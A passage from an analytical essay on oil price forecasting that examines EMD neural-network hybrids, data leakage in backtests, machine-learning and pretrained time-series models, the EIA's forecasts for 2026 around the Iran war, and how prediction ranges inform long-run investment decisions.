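| 4 weeks | 3.21 | 4.24 | 2.28 | 1 of 9 |
| 8 weeks | 3.87 | 4.41 | 3.05 | 3 of 9 |
| 12 weeks | 5.06 | 4.85 | 4.02 | 5 of 9 |
| 16 weeks | 5.48 | 6.05 | 5.15 | 2 of 9 |
| 20 weeks | 8.75 | 8.20 | 5.81 | 8 of 9 |
| 24 weeks | 6.58 | 8.82 | 6.51 | 1 of 9 |

The best hybrid's error was 29% lower than that of the no-change forecast at four weeks, but only 1% lower at 24 weeks. Plain networks did worse than the no-change forecast at both horizons. In a significance test, at least one network beat the no-change forecast at every horizon except 24 weeks, where the p-value was 0.51.

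At every horizon, the best hybrid included the end correction, but it used the direct strategy at 4, 8 and 16 weeks and the multiple-output strategy at the others. A forecaster in January 2008 could not have known which strategy to choose. Xiong and colleagues recommend the multiple-output version, partly because it is faster. For four-week forecasts, it took about two and a half minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the direct version.

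The hybrid's large lead at 20 weeks looks doubtful. The no-change forecast's error jumps from 5.48 at 16 weeks to 8.75 at 20, then falls to 6.58 at 24. The error should change fairly smoothly, because these forecasts overlap heavily and use the same prices. If the 20-week error were midway between the 16- and 24-week figures, at about 6.0, the hybrid's lead would shrink from 34% to about 4%.

The networks look far better on the second accuracy measure, MASE, but its values are hard to believe. At four weeks, the no-change forecast and the end-corrected multiple-output hybrid both have a SMAPE of 3.21, yet their MASEs are 3.69 and 0.83. MASE divides every model's average dollar error by the same number, so two models with equal percentage errors should have similar MASEs unless one makes nearly all its errors when oil is expensive and the other when it is cheap.

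A rough check suggests that the networks' MASE values are wrong. WTI averaged about $79 between 2009 and 2011, so the no-change forecast's SMAPE of 3.21 corresponds to an error of about $5. Its MASE of 3.69 then implies that the price moved by about $1.40 in an average week of the training period, which is plausible. The hybrid's MASE would require an average weekly move of about $6, far too much for a period when oil mostly cost less than $70. At 24 weeks, the best hybrid's SMAPE implies an average error of about $10, but its MASE of 1.14 would mean an error of only about $1.60, even though the test period includes the fall from $145 to $30.

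The directional results are also hard to interpret. The best hybrid predicted the direction correctly 88% of the time at four weeks and 66% at 24, but the printed formula measures direction from the price one week before the target date, which the forecaster could not have known. The no-change forecast scored 62% at four weeks, but it should score about 50% under that formula if weekly changes are unpredictable, or 100% if direction is measured from the date of the forecast.

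Xiong and colleagues don't mention that the EIA series they used averages daily prices over each week. With five trading days, using the last price of the week instead would lower the typical error of the no-change forecast by about 3% at four weeks and 0.5% at 24. Averaging therefore explains little of the hybrid's 29% lead at four weeks, but its effect at 24 weeks is nearly half the size of the hybrid's 1% lead.

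Even if these results are accurate, they only cover horizons shorter than six months. In their review of earlier work, Xiong and colleagues list an EMD network with forecasts up to 60 months ahead, but they describe its multi-step forecasts as unsatisfactory.

### How future prices can leak into a backtest

The hybrids' forecasts may also have used future prices. EMD fits curves through the peaks and troughs of a series, and the value of those curves at any date depends partly on later prices. If a researcher decomposes the whole series before splitting it into training and test periods, the components on each forecast date contain information about later prices. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) calls this data leakage.

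A simpler kind of smoothing shows how this works. Suppose the slow component is the average of last week's price, this week's and next week's. If the prices are $70, $72 and $78, the slow component this week is $73.33. A network that has this number and the first two prices can calculate the third exactly:

3 × 73.33 − 70 − 72 = 78.

If the slow component is instead a five-week average centred on the current week, a model can calculate the next two weeks' prices from its recent values. Even if oil follows a random walk, a four-week forecast then has two weeks of unknown shocks instead of four. This lowers the typical error by 1 − √(2/4), or 29%. At 24 weeks, the reduction is 1 − √(22/24), or 4%.

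Xiong and colleagues' best hybrid had leads of 29% and 1% at these horizons. The close match at four weeks is a coincidence, and the leads at the horizons in between fit less well. But the calculation shows that two weeks of leaked prices would be enough to produce a lead of that size even if prices were unpredictable.

To avoid leakage, a researcher has to repeat the decomposition on each forecast date, using only the prices available by then. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that components from the whole series depend on later months, then uses this procedure with a related method. Xiong and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. They also rescaled all prices to between 0 and 1, but do not say whether they set the scale from the training period alone. A scale based on the whole series would reflect the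 $145 peak of 2008 even in forecasts made before it.

One of their results suggests that they did not decompose the whole series at once. If they had, its only ends would have been in January 2000 and December 2011, and the end correction should have made little difference in most of the test period. Yet it lowered the direct hybrid's SMAPE at four weeks from 3.87 to 2.28. They may therefore have split the series before decomposing it, or repeated the decomposition at each date. If they split it only once, in January 2008, later prices would still have affected earlier components within the test period.

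Xu and Wang (2023), in *Limited information limits accuracy*, tested the problem on monthly Brent and WTI prices by applying a variant of EMD only to past data in a rolling window. Contrary to most earlier studies, they found that decomposition did little to improve forecasts, and they concluded that decomposing the whole series at once overstates accuracy. This is the strongest reason to distrust hybrid models whose papers do not describe how the series was decomposed.

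Xu and Wang found that a rolling model that removes noise from past prices before forecasting did better than the other models in their study, particularly for what they call long-term forecasts. The long-term advantage is plausible because a brief price spike is little help in predicting the price much later. But this comparison does not establish that the model would beat simply using the month-end price as the forecast.

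### Comparisons that leave out the no-change forecast

Comparing a hybrid only with another network can make a poor forecast look successful. In Xiong and colleagues' 24-week test, the iterated EMD hybrid without the end correction had a 21% lower error than the plain iterated network, but it was still 30% less accurate than assuming no change.

Such comparisons are common. *The Role of Deep Learning in Financial Asset Management* (2025), a systematic review, raises the concern that few studies include a naive forecast. It lists two hybrid models that forecast daily WTI prices. One uses data from 2010 to 2019, forecasts only the next day, and is compared with three other types of network. The other uses data from 1986 to 2016, forecasts up to four days ahead, and is compared with networks and other models.

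*A Hybrid CEEMDAN-HOA-Transformer-GRU Model for Crude Oil Futures Price Forecasting* tests a more complicated hybrid, which combines decomposition with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Sorting the components by complexity lowered the typical error by 37% for WTI and 35% for Brent. These figures measure only the effect of adding that step, so they don't show whether the complete model is more accurate than using today's price as the forecast.

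### Machine learning up to five years ahead

*Machine Learning and Oil Price Point and Density Forecasting* (Costa, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) provides a much more useful test for long horizons. It forecasts the real Brent price with 22 methods and includes a no-change benchmark. None of the methods is a neural network, but several automatically choose predictors from 630 series built from 315 economic and financial variables. Costa and colleagues first fitted the models to data for 1991–2005, then added new observations one at a time and scored the forecasts up to June 2020.

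The adaptive lasso and elastic net are linear regressions that shrink many coefficients to zero or close to it. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each of which groups past data by the values of the predictors. The table gives MSPE ratios calculated from the published errors. The five-year results come from quarterly data and the others from monthly data.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
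|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lasso | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 1.492 | 4.341 |
| Elastic net | 0.624 | 0.819 | 0.861 | 1.218 | 1.736 | 4.684 |
| Random forest | 0.754 | 0.933 | 0.968 | 1.033 | 1.355 | 2.117 |
| Average of many simple models | 2.083 | 1.026 | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.600 | 0.646 |
| Brent futures | 0.628 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.850 | 0.682 | 0.639 |
| Schwartz-Smith model (median) | 0.633 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.852 | 0.737 | 0.751 |

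The ranking of the methods almost reverses as the horizon gets longer, so a model chosen for its one-month accuracy would have done very badly at long horizons. The adaptive lasso was the best of the 22 methods at one month, but at five years its MSPE was more than four times that of the no-change forecast. The average of many simple models was the worst at one month and the best at two years.

The machine-learning models seem to have extrapolated the long price rise that dominated their early training data. A forecast that extended the past five years' growth for another five had a ratio of 5.2, not much worse than the adaptive lasso or elastic net. At the two-year horizon, a large part of the elastic net's losses comes from its forecasts for a few months in early 2011, made in early 2009 just after the price had collapsed.

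The 38% gain at one month probably reflects the use of recent prices more than machine learning. Brent futures from the last trading day of the month had almost the same ratio, which suggests that the target was a monthly average. If so, dividing the adaptive lasso's 0.619 by the month-end ratio calculated earlier gives about 1.16, so the latest price would have been a more accurate forecast than the lasso. After the same adjustment, the elastic net would still have a gain of about 7% at three months and 9% at six. Even these gains may be too high, because Costa and colleagues used revised data and warn that some of it would not have been available in time for the forecasts.

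The longer-run successes are larger but rest on few separate outcomes. The five-year test has 39 quarterly forecasts, which cover fewer than three separate five-year periods. At two years, the average of simple models gained most of its advantage between 2014 and 2016. Constructing that average also required some judgement, because some of the simple models can produce very poor forecasts. Costa and colleagues discarded individual forecasts above $400 or below −$30 a barrel before averaging.

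A 90% forecast range should contain the actual price nine times out of ten. Ranges based on the random walk, Brent futures and the Schwartz-Smith model generally came close to this, and more methods came close at short horizons than at long ones. Selecting variables from a large data set therefore gave no clear advantage in describing long-run uncertainty.

In mid-2020, Costa and colleagues used some of their monthly models to forecast a Brent price of $40 to $58 for June 2022, in June 2020 dollars. In June 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Brent was above $100. Producer prices would have had to rise by more than 70% in two years to bring that price within the forecast range, and they rose by much less. The forecasters could not reasonably have foreseen the invasion, but the spread between the models' forecasts was a poor guide to how wrong all of them could be.

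Other tree-based models have done better at forecasting extreme outcomes. In *Risky Oil*, Baumeister, Huber and Marcellino combined decision trees with changing volatility. Their model forecast the tails of the price distribution more accurately than a random walk, quantile regressions and a Bayesian VAR. This matches the earlier finding that nonlinear patterns in oil prices help predict the size of price moves more than their direction.

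*Quantifying the role of interest rates, the Dollar and Covid* (2022) reports "very large gains" in forecasting Brent with random forests and 11 explanatory variables. These gains may not extend to long horizons. In Costa and colleagues' results, a random forest had a 25% lower MSPE than the no-change forecast at one month, a smaller reduction than averaging alone could produce, and a higher MSPE from one year onwards.

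### Models pretrained on other series

Most neural networks for oil prices initially use only information from the series they are fitted to. Developers instead train a time-series foundation model on many series, and a forecaster then gives it the recent history of a new one without re-estimating its parameters. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting. On a benchmark of 97 varied tasks, all three pretrained models it compares were more accurate overall than every statistical or neural baseline it lists.

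Pretraining on many series is worth trying on oil because, in the earlier calculations, estimation errors eliminated the advantage of a correct mean-reverting model at the five-year horizon. Pretraining might improve the estimate of how fast prices revert, though it would help less with estimating the long-run level of the oil price.

Results for other prices are mixed. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 17 methods on monthly US corn, soybean, wheat and cotton prices, up to 12 months ahead. Five pretrained models ranked first to fifth, and a naive forecast ranked sixth. The networks trained from scratch ranked between 10th and 16th. With only 200 to 400 monthly prices, the extra flexibility of those networks hurt their accuracy more than it helped, as with the plain networks in Xiong and colleagues' test.

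Wang and Zhang also forecast the average price over a marketing year and compared the results with the US Department of Agriculture's futures-based forecasts. For 2017–2024, excluding the Covid period, the best pretrained model's average error was lower than the department's by 55% for wheat, 18.5% for corn and 7% for soybeans. The department's forecasts were better for cotton.

These gains do not show that pretrained models generally beat futures prices. For wheat, 14 of the 17 methods beat the official forecast, including at least nine that were not pretrained, so the official forecast was probably unusually poor. The best pretrained model also differed by crop, and nobody could have been sure in advance which to pick. The monthly prices are averages of what farmers received over the whole month, which could make the naive forecast easier to beat than a recent market price.

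Financial markets have been harder to forecast. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) describes a test by Konat and Sarwas in which four pretrained models failed to outperform a random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments. It also describes "forecast collapse", in which pretrained models produce almost flat forecasts of hourly share returns because those returns are hard to predict. If a price is close to a random walk, a flat forecast may be right, but it is no better than assuming no change.

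Leakage is harder to rule out for pretrained models than for EMD. If a model's training data runs to 2025, it may include the prices in a test covering 2017–2024. Leaving out the test series isn't enough, because related series contain some of the same information. For example, training on diesel prices from 2022 could help a model "forecast" crude for that year. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, relies on developers to report such overlap, which its paper describes as the only practical option for a public benchmark.

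Language models have a similar problem, since their training text may describe what later happened to oil prices. Researchers have mostly used these models to turn news into numerical signals. *Beyond Polarity* (2026) does this for WTI futures and finds that several measures of sentiment can improve forecasts of weekly returns. Even if leakage did not affect this result, it would only show predictability one week ahead.

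Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, calls pretrained models "a real shift in how forecasts get produced". It will take years to establish whether they can forecast oil prices over long horizons, because the cleanest test is to publish forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. A five-year forecast made in December 2026 can't be scored until December 2031.

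## The record of published forecasts, up to the 2026 war

Government agencies, banks and survey firms have published oil price forecasts for decades, and anyone can compare them with actual prices. Backtests often look too accurate because they use data from after the forecast date, or because someone picked the model after seeing which one worked. A forecast published before the event avoids both faults.

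There are few long-range forecasts to judge, because they usually come out once a year. Agencies also keep changing their models, so an agency's errors from 1990 may be a poor guide to its accuracy today. Choosing which forecaster to study can reintroduce hindsight, because if 50 banks publish forecasts, one of them will probably have predicted the last price spike by luck.

Some published figures are not meant as predictions. The reference case, the main scenario in the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*, looks decades ahead and assumes that current laws and regulations stay the same. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* but still score the reference case as a forecast. That seems fair, since companies and governments often use it as one.

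### Surveys and short-term official forecasts

Alquist and colleagues tested expert surveys and the EIA's quarterly forecasts of the nominal oil price. Only the EIA's forecast one quarter ahead was significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast. At one year, none of the survey forecasts was significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast. They also found that American households' long-term expectations for petrol prices, taken from a University of Michigan survey, were close to a no-change forecast after adjusting for inflation.

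Garratt, Petrella and Zhang (2022) are more favourable to the EIA, finding that its oil market forecasts clearly beat a simple random walk on the usual symmetric measures of error. But the EIA predicts average prices. If daily prices follow a random walk, a random walk forecast one quarter ahead has a 49% lower MSPE when it uses the last daily price instead of the last quarter's average. Beating a random walk at that horizon is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill until someone repeats the test with the last daily price.

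Garratt and colleagues also find that the EIA's forecasts are biased, and that the biases change over time. A biased forecast can still be sensible if errors in one direction do more harm. Suppose an agency thinks the price is equally likely to end up above or below $70, with a standard deviation of 30% in logs. If a forecast that is too low does twice as much harm as one that is too high by the same amount, the agency should publish about $80. But this explanation can account for almost any bias after the event, especially if the relative harm may also change over time, as Garratt and colleagues infer for oil prices.

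Garratt, Petrella and Zhang (2026) examine how far ahead the forecasts contain any information in a later paper, *The Predictive Content of U.S. Energy Information Administration Oil Market Forecasts*. The limit is up to six quarters for most American variables, including measures of demand, supply and stocks. Forecasts for the world market are less informative. Researchers usually define this limit as the horizon beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average, which is easier to beat than a no-change forecast when a price moves slowly. Even by that standard, a limit of 18 months is short for someone developing an oil field.

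### Official projections up to 15 years ahead

The longest test is *Oil Price Forecasts for the Long Term* (Bernard, Khalaf and colleagues, 2017). It examined annual oil price forecasts from the National Energy Modeling System, the computer model behind the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*, at horizons of up to 15 years. The forecasts beat a random walk near both ends of that range but not in the middle.

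The EIA's success at short horizons may be partly due to timing. According to Kaack and colleagues, the EIA has released the outlook in April since the late 1980s, when a quarter of the year's prices are already known. If the benchmark is the previous year's average price, the EIA has much more recent information, which can be a large advantage at a one-year horizon.

Timing cannot explain the result at 15 years, because more recent prices make very little difference that far ahead. The EIA could have done well by luck, though, because there are few separate outcomes. Kaack and colleagues' data run from the 1982 outlook to prices for 2015, a span with room for only two separate 15-year periods. Even at a horizon of 13 years, the data include only 16 forecast errors, which overlap heavily.

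Bernard and colleagues also find that simple econometric models were often at least as accurate as the EIA's model at the longer horizons. Forecasters therefore probably did not need a detailed model of the American energy system to make successful long-range forecasts. Simple models with coefficients that change over time were generally stable in their accuracy. Combining forecasts further improved accuracy somewhat at intermediate horizons, where the EIA's model had not beaten the random walk.

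Since 1996, the EIA has compared its old long-range projections with outcomes. Kaack and colleagues used these comparisons to score the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014 on 18 quantities. For 10 of them, assuming no change was more accurate than the reference case. Most of the 18 are quantities such as electricity sales and coal production, so this count does not measure how well the EIA projects oil prices. Kaack and colleagues also tried correcting each new projection for the typical error of earlier ones. This helped for only two quantities, neither of them the oil price, which is consistent with the finding that the EIA's biases do not last.

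### Forecasts for 2026

In late 2025 oil prices were falling, and the EIA expected them to fall further because the world was producing more oil than it used. In January 2026 it expected stocks to grow by 2.8 million barrels a day over the year. War with Iran began on 28 February and closed the Strait of Hormuz. The EIA estimated that producers around the Gulf had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day at the peak in May, almost four times the surplus it had expected.

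The table shows the EIA's forecasts of the average Brent spot price. The figure for October 2025 is from S&P Global's *Oil prices to decline as global oversupply builds through 2026* (2025), and those for April and May 2026 are from Rigzone's *USA EIA Reveals Latest Oil Price Forecasts*. The others are from the EIA's monthly outlooks.

| Forecast published | Average for 2026 | Average for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
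| October 2025 | $52 | – |
| November 2025 | $55 | – |
| December 2025 | about $55 | – |
| January 2026 | $56 | $54 |
| February 2026 | $58 | $53 |
| March 2026 | $79 | $64 |
| April 2026 | $96 | $76 |
| May 2026 | $95 | $79 |
| July 2026 | about $82 | – |
| September 2026 | $91 | $74 |
| October 2026 | $96 | $84 |
| November 2026 | $97 | – |

The EIA's forecasts of November and December 2025 were both more than $40 below its latest estimate of the outcome. In December, it expected about $55 throughout 2026. Brent then rose from $62 on 2 January to $72 on 30 January, partly because of tension with Iran. In its February forecast, the EIA noted that a conflict affecting the Strait of Hormuz could reduce oil exports, but it assumed that Iran's output would stay stable. It raised its forecast for 2026 by only $2 and lowered the one for 2027 by $1. On 10 March, in its first outlook after the war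 began, the EIA (2026) raised its 2026 forecast by $21, and in April it added another $17.

The next table uses a no-change forecast as the benchmark, set at the latest daily price in the EIA's figures. The third-quarter forecast, made in January, is from Rigzone's *EIA Sees Brent Price Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026). The third-quarter outcome is the average of the monthly prices for July to September, using the July figure implied by Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA sees Brent near $90/bbl in second-half 2026 amid Middle East disruptions*. The full-year outcome is the EIA's November estimate, so it may still change slightly.

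| Forecast | EIA | No change | Outcome | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, made in January | $55 | $62 | $96 | 1.4 |
| Year 2026, made in January | $56 | $62 | $97 | 1.4 |
| Year 2026, made in February | $58 | $72 | $97 | 2.4 |

The EIA's forecast was less accurate than a no-change forecast each time, but both were far too low. In January, the no-change forecast was $35 below the year's likely average, and the EIA's was $41 below it.

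Later forecasts for 2026 look much more accurate, partly because most of the year was already over. By October, the EIA was forecasting only the last three months, so a $14 increase in its fourth-quarter forecast raised the annual average by just $3.50. Forecasts for the fourth quarter alone are a better test. In September the EIA expected an average of $91, the same as the average price in August, so it was in effect forecasting no change. After attacks on a Saudi pipeline pushed the September average to $114, the EIA raised its fourth-quarter forecast to $105.

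October then averaged $124. November and December would have to average about $96 for the EIA's quarterly forecast of $105 to be right, and $109 for a no-change forecast of $114 to be right. Front-month futures were at about $92 in early December, which favours the EIA unless spot cargoes again cost far more than futures.

The forecasts for 2027 disagree much more. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, expected oil to average $120 in the first half of the year, while the EIA expected $84 for the whole year. Both can be right only if oil averages $48 in the second half. The EIA had raised its forecast from $74 when the spot price rose by $23 between August and September. If that revision reflects only the price shock, the EIA assumed the shock had a half-life of roughly seven to eleven months. Schwartz and Smith estimated a similar half-life, six or seven months, from futures prices in the 1990s.

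### Why one war cannot settle the question

In January, the EIA forecast that Brent would average $56 in 2026, only $6 below the no-change forecast of $62. The EIA's forecast would be the more accurate of the two if the price averaged less than $59. Without the war, the expected surplus might well have kept it below that level. This would have counted as evidence that the EIA can predict oil prices, even though its analysts would have known no more in January than they did.

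The war has even more influence when errors are squared. The EIA's squared error for 2026 was about 1,680, compared with 1,230 for the no-change forecast, a difference of about 450. If the EIA misses by $8 in a normal year and the no-change forecast misses by $10, the EIA's advantage is 36 a year, and it would need about 13 such years to make up for 2026. A single extreme year can therefore erase a long record of modest skill or give a forecaster with no skill a good record.

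The number of failed forecasts is also misleading. The EIA published five forecasts for 2026 between October and February, and all of them were too low because of the war. Other forecasters who expected a surplus would have missed for the same reason. Adding their errors to the EIA's would make the sample larger, but the errors would still all come from one event.

A central forecast can also be reasonable when the actual price turns out to be far from it. Suppose that in January an analyst saw a 5% chance of a war that would raise the average price to $100, and otherwise expected $56. The probability-weighted average is $58.20, and the most likely outcome is still $56. A refiner or an airline needs a range, because it can't see from either figure that oil might cost $100.

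### Ranges from past errors and option prices

A prediction interval gives a range and the chance that the outcome will fall inside it. The simplest way to make one is to collect a forecaster's past errors at the same horizon and apply them to the new forecast. For prices, Kaack and colleagues measure the error in logs:

log error = ln(forecast) − ln(outcome).

This treats a price that turns out twice as high as forecast and one that turns out half as high as equally large misses. If past five-year errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are roughly normal, then

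80% range = forecast × e^(±1.28 × 0.5).

Around a forecast of $80, that is $42 to $152. The range extends much further above the forecast than below it.

Another approach estimates uncertainty from how far the price itself moved over every past five-year span, rather than from the forecaster's record. These movements are the errors a no-change forecast would have made. When Kaack and colleagues compared four methods, this one gave the best ranges for the oil price, in both nominal and constant dollars. The EIA's past long-range errors therefore seem to have been a less useful guide to uncertainty in oil prices than the history of the price. For most other quantities, ranges based on the forecaster's past errors were better.

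Option prices are a third source of forecasts. An option to buy oil at $120 pays off only if the price goes higher, so it costs more when traders think that is likely. Together, the costs of options to buy at many different prices imply the odds of a range of outcomes. These costs also include a charge for insurance, so they may overstate the chance of a spike that buyers badly want protection against.

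The EIA has published market-based ranges of this kind for WTI. In February 2016, the 95% range for May was $21 to $58, according to *EIA Short-Term Energy Outlook*, a summary of old editions. WTI averaged about $47 in May. Such ranges are hard to extend over long horizons. Scaling this one up with the square root of time gives a five-year range of about $4 to $340. That calculation assumes that volatility, which was unusually high in early 2016, would stay that high for five years.

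### How often the ranges contain the outcome

Forecasters could capture almost every outcome by making their ranges enormous, so Kaack and colleagues use a score that also rewards narrow ranges. For a set of equally likely scenarios it is

score = average distance from scenarios to outcome − ½ × average distance between scenarios,

where the second average covers all pairs, including each scenario paired with itself. Lower is better. For a single forecast the score is just the absolute error. The invented examples below show how the score balances the two aims.

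| Scenarios | Score if oil costs $80 | Score if oil costs $130 |
|---|---|---|
| $80 only | 0 | 50 |
| $60, $80 and $100 | 4.4 | 41.1 |
| $40, $80 and $120 | 8.9 | 32.2 |

The wide set costs a little when the central forecast is right and helps a lot when it is badly wrong.

Kaack and colleagues applied this score to outlooks from 2003 to 2014, building each range only from earlier data. The EIA publishes high and low scenarios beside its reference case, but the range between them contained the outcome only 14% of the time on average across the 18 quantities. For every quantity, the best of the four statistical methods scored significantly better than the scenarios. The EIA attaches no probability to its scenarios, so these misses do not contradict its claims, but a reader who took the highest and lowest as the limits of what was likely would usually have been wrong.

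Soft Machines' blog post *Nobody knows anything (oil price edition)* compares the EIA's old projections with the real price of oil. Within a few years, a large, unexpected rise took the price above the projections made in 2000. In 2010 the EIA published a much wider range, with the high case more than three times the low one by the end of the decade. Within about five years, the price had been both above the high case and below the low one.

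Ranges based on past errors can fail too. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting* (Agovic, 2026) applied the same methods to the EIA's monthly forecasts from 2004 to 2024, which look up to 24 months ahead. Ranges based on a normal distribution understated the chance of extreme price spikes, and ranges that used the actual pattern of past errors generally did better. Kaack and colleagues had found the normal distribution good enough for most quantities, probably partly because they used annual figures, in which a spike lasting a few weeks mostly averages out.

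If the real price of oil typically changes by 15% a quarter, as Hamilton found, the standard deviation over three quarters is about 26%. In January 2026, this would have given a 95% range of $33 to $92 around the EIA's third-quarter forecast of $55, and $37 to $103 around the no-change forecast of $62. The actual price was $96, just above the first range and inside the second. The price that followed the closure of the world's most important oil route was therefore unusual, but not outside what we would expect from half a century of oil prices.

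This single check cannot establish which range was better calibrated, since even a correct 95% range misses one time in twenty. Calibration is nearly impossible to test over long horizons because 40 years contain only eight separate five-year periods. A correct 80% range would contain all eight outcomes 17% of the time and so look too wide. A range with only a 50% chance of containing each outcome would contain at least six of the eight 14% of the time and so look about right.

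### What a range adds to a long-run decision

Most published energy outlooks still don't include probabilities. Kaack and colleagues list the EIA, the International Energy Agency, Shell, ExxonMobil and Statoil among those that publish central projections, often with alternative scenarios, without saying how likely they are. For someone investing over many years, the probabilities would be more useful than the central projection.

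Take the oil field that breaks even at $85, for which the no-change forecast five years ahead was $100 and the mean-reverting one $77.50. With the same monthly volatility as before, the two models imply these ranges:

| Model | Central forecast | 80% range | Chance of a price below $85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $100 | $42 to $237 | 40% |
| Mean reversion | $77.50 | $41 to $147 | 57% |

The central forecasts support opposite decisions, but their ranges are too wide to justify much confidence in either. Both models give a one-in-ten chance of a price below about $42.

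That figure matters more than the central forecast when a company decides how much to borrow. Under either model, a company that can still pay its lenders with oil at $40 can survive most of the bad outcomes, while one that needs $70 to stay solvent is taking a large risk. A company that can drill in stages, or wait a year before committing the rest of the money, can also use the width of the range to estimate how much that flexibility could be worth.

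The models differ most on the chance of a very high price. Oil has a one in ten chance of costing more than $237 under no change, and more than $147 under mean reversion. Which model is right therefore matters more to an airline or a government worried about expensive oil than to the oil company. The mean-reverting range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the long-run level.
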